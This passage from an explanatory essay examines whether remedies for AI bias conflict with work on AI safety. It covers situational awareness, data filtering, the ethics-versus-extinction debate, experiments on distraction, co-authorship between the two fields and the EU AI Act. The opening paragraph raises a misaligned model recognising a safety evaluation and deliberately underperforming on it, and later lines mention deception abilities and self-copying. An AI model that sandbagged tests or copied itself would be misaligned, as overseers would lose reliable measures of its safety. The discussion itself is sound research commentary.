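If a remedy for bias makes a model more competent, it might also make goal failure worse. Jha and colleagues give the example of situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own circumstances. Better situational awareness could prevent some mistakes, but it could also help a misaligned model recognise a safety evaluation and deliberately do badly on it.

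The argument applies to some remedies much more than others. Adding photographs of Pakistani weddings makes an image classifier better at its task without raising concern about an AI takeover. Teaching a general-purpose model more about neglected groups could create a conflict if the same training improved its other abilities. But people who worry about takeover have little reason to object to the health algorithm's new label, which changed what the algorithm was good at without making it much more capable overall, or to Karvonen and Marks's edit, which left their models slightly less capable. The conflict is therefore most likely where bias comes from too few examples or too little skill, and least likely where it comes from wrong labels.

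Jha and colleagues concede that some techniques, such as filtering training data and having outsiders evaluate models, can serve several aims. Tice and colleagues' experiment supports filtering, since removing discussion of AI from the training text reduced misaligned choices. But that filter was not designed to catch racist or sexist writing, and one that was would miss most stories about evil machines. Outside evaluation has the same difficulty, because an audit meant to find discrimination could end up testing whether a model can copy itself, or the reverse.

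Nobody knows how often the aims conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues leave this to future experiments, asking how much training against false statements also improves abilities useful for deception, and whether models with more situational awareness are better at underperforming on safety tests. Their examples make a conflict plausible but do not establish that it is common or large. Jha and colleagues reply that people who think the aims are broadly complementary also need evidence, and say they have found no published argument for that view.

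### The dispute over attention

Even technically compatible remedies compete for money, researchers and political attention. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and is known for her research on face recognition, thinks the most urgent risks from AI are bias, discrimination and the concentration of power in technology companies, according to the Center for Humane Technology. She calls people harmed by AI the "excoded". The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023) gives the examples of Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid, whom police falsely arrested because of AI.

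In *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, an interview with Strickland, Buolamwini said the "x-risk" (existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or future) that concerned her was "the x-risk of being excoded". She mentioned weapons that make their own decisions to kill, and systems that kill people slowly by keeping them from health care, housing and work. The journal *Nature* went further in an editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

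In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Yoshua Bengio acknowledges that AI already causes harm by amplifying discrimination. He told the publication Obsolete that the choice between AI ethics and AI safety is a false one. *Isn't the real concern with AI that it's biased?* quotes him asking, by analogy with climate change, whether we should ignore future sea level rise because there are already droughts.

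The analogy is a good answer to anyone who thinks a present harm makes a future one unimportant. But droughts and rising seas have a common cause, so cutting emissions helps with both. If bias and goal failure need different remedies, AI developers are more like a city that has to divide its budget between reservoirs and sea walls. The city should probably build some of each, but we can't work out how much of each from the analogy.

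Critics also make the stronger claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this claim into steps. In one version, the talk increases hype and investment, which distract people from current problems. The paper suggests a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and rapid development then made people more worried about extinction. Even if the talk attracted investment, critics would still need to show that the investment reduced work on present harms.

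*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms, using three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants generally thought more likely than catastrophe.

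One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance.

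These experiments are good evidence that worrying about extinction does not make people worry less about bias. But funding is more limited than worry, because a foundation cannot spend the same grant twice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding about individuals but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulation unresolved. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias from the *International AI Safety Report* in 2026, not necessarily because of fear of extinction, but a survey of the public cannot detect a change of that kind.

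Researchers tend to work within one field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It measured who writes papers together, although Jha and colleagues describe it as research on citations. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. A chain of at most five collaborations connected the two researchers in 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. The figure would have been 21.5 per cent if the same people had belonged to the two fields at random.

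Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that a few people connect the fields, since the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between them. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of this concentration has little to do with the divide. About half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. Co-authorship can't be used to tell who reads or borrows from whom. Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, observed that the two groups often work on similar problems.

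Roytburg and Miller recommend using interpretability tools from safety research to audit systems for bias. Karvonen and Marks did something close to this, and their remedy for bias drew on money and expertise from AI safety. Marks works at Anthropic, and Karvonen had a grant from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research.

### Separate duties in European law

The European Union's AI Act sets different duties for the two dangers. Providers of high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants, must check their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to reduce them. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include problems of control related to "alignment with human intent". The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Those for high-risk systems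 were postponed and will start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Jha and colleagues complain that the Act discusses audits without distinguishing between the different meanings of alignment. An official who orders an alignment audit therefore has little guidance on whether to test for demographic bias or for a model's ability to copy itself, which require very different methods.
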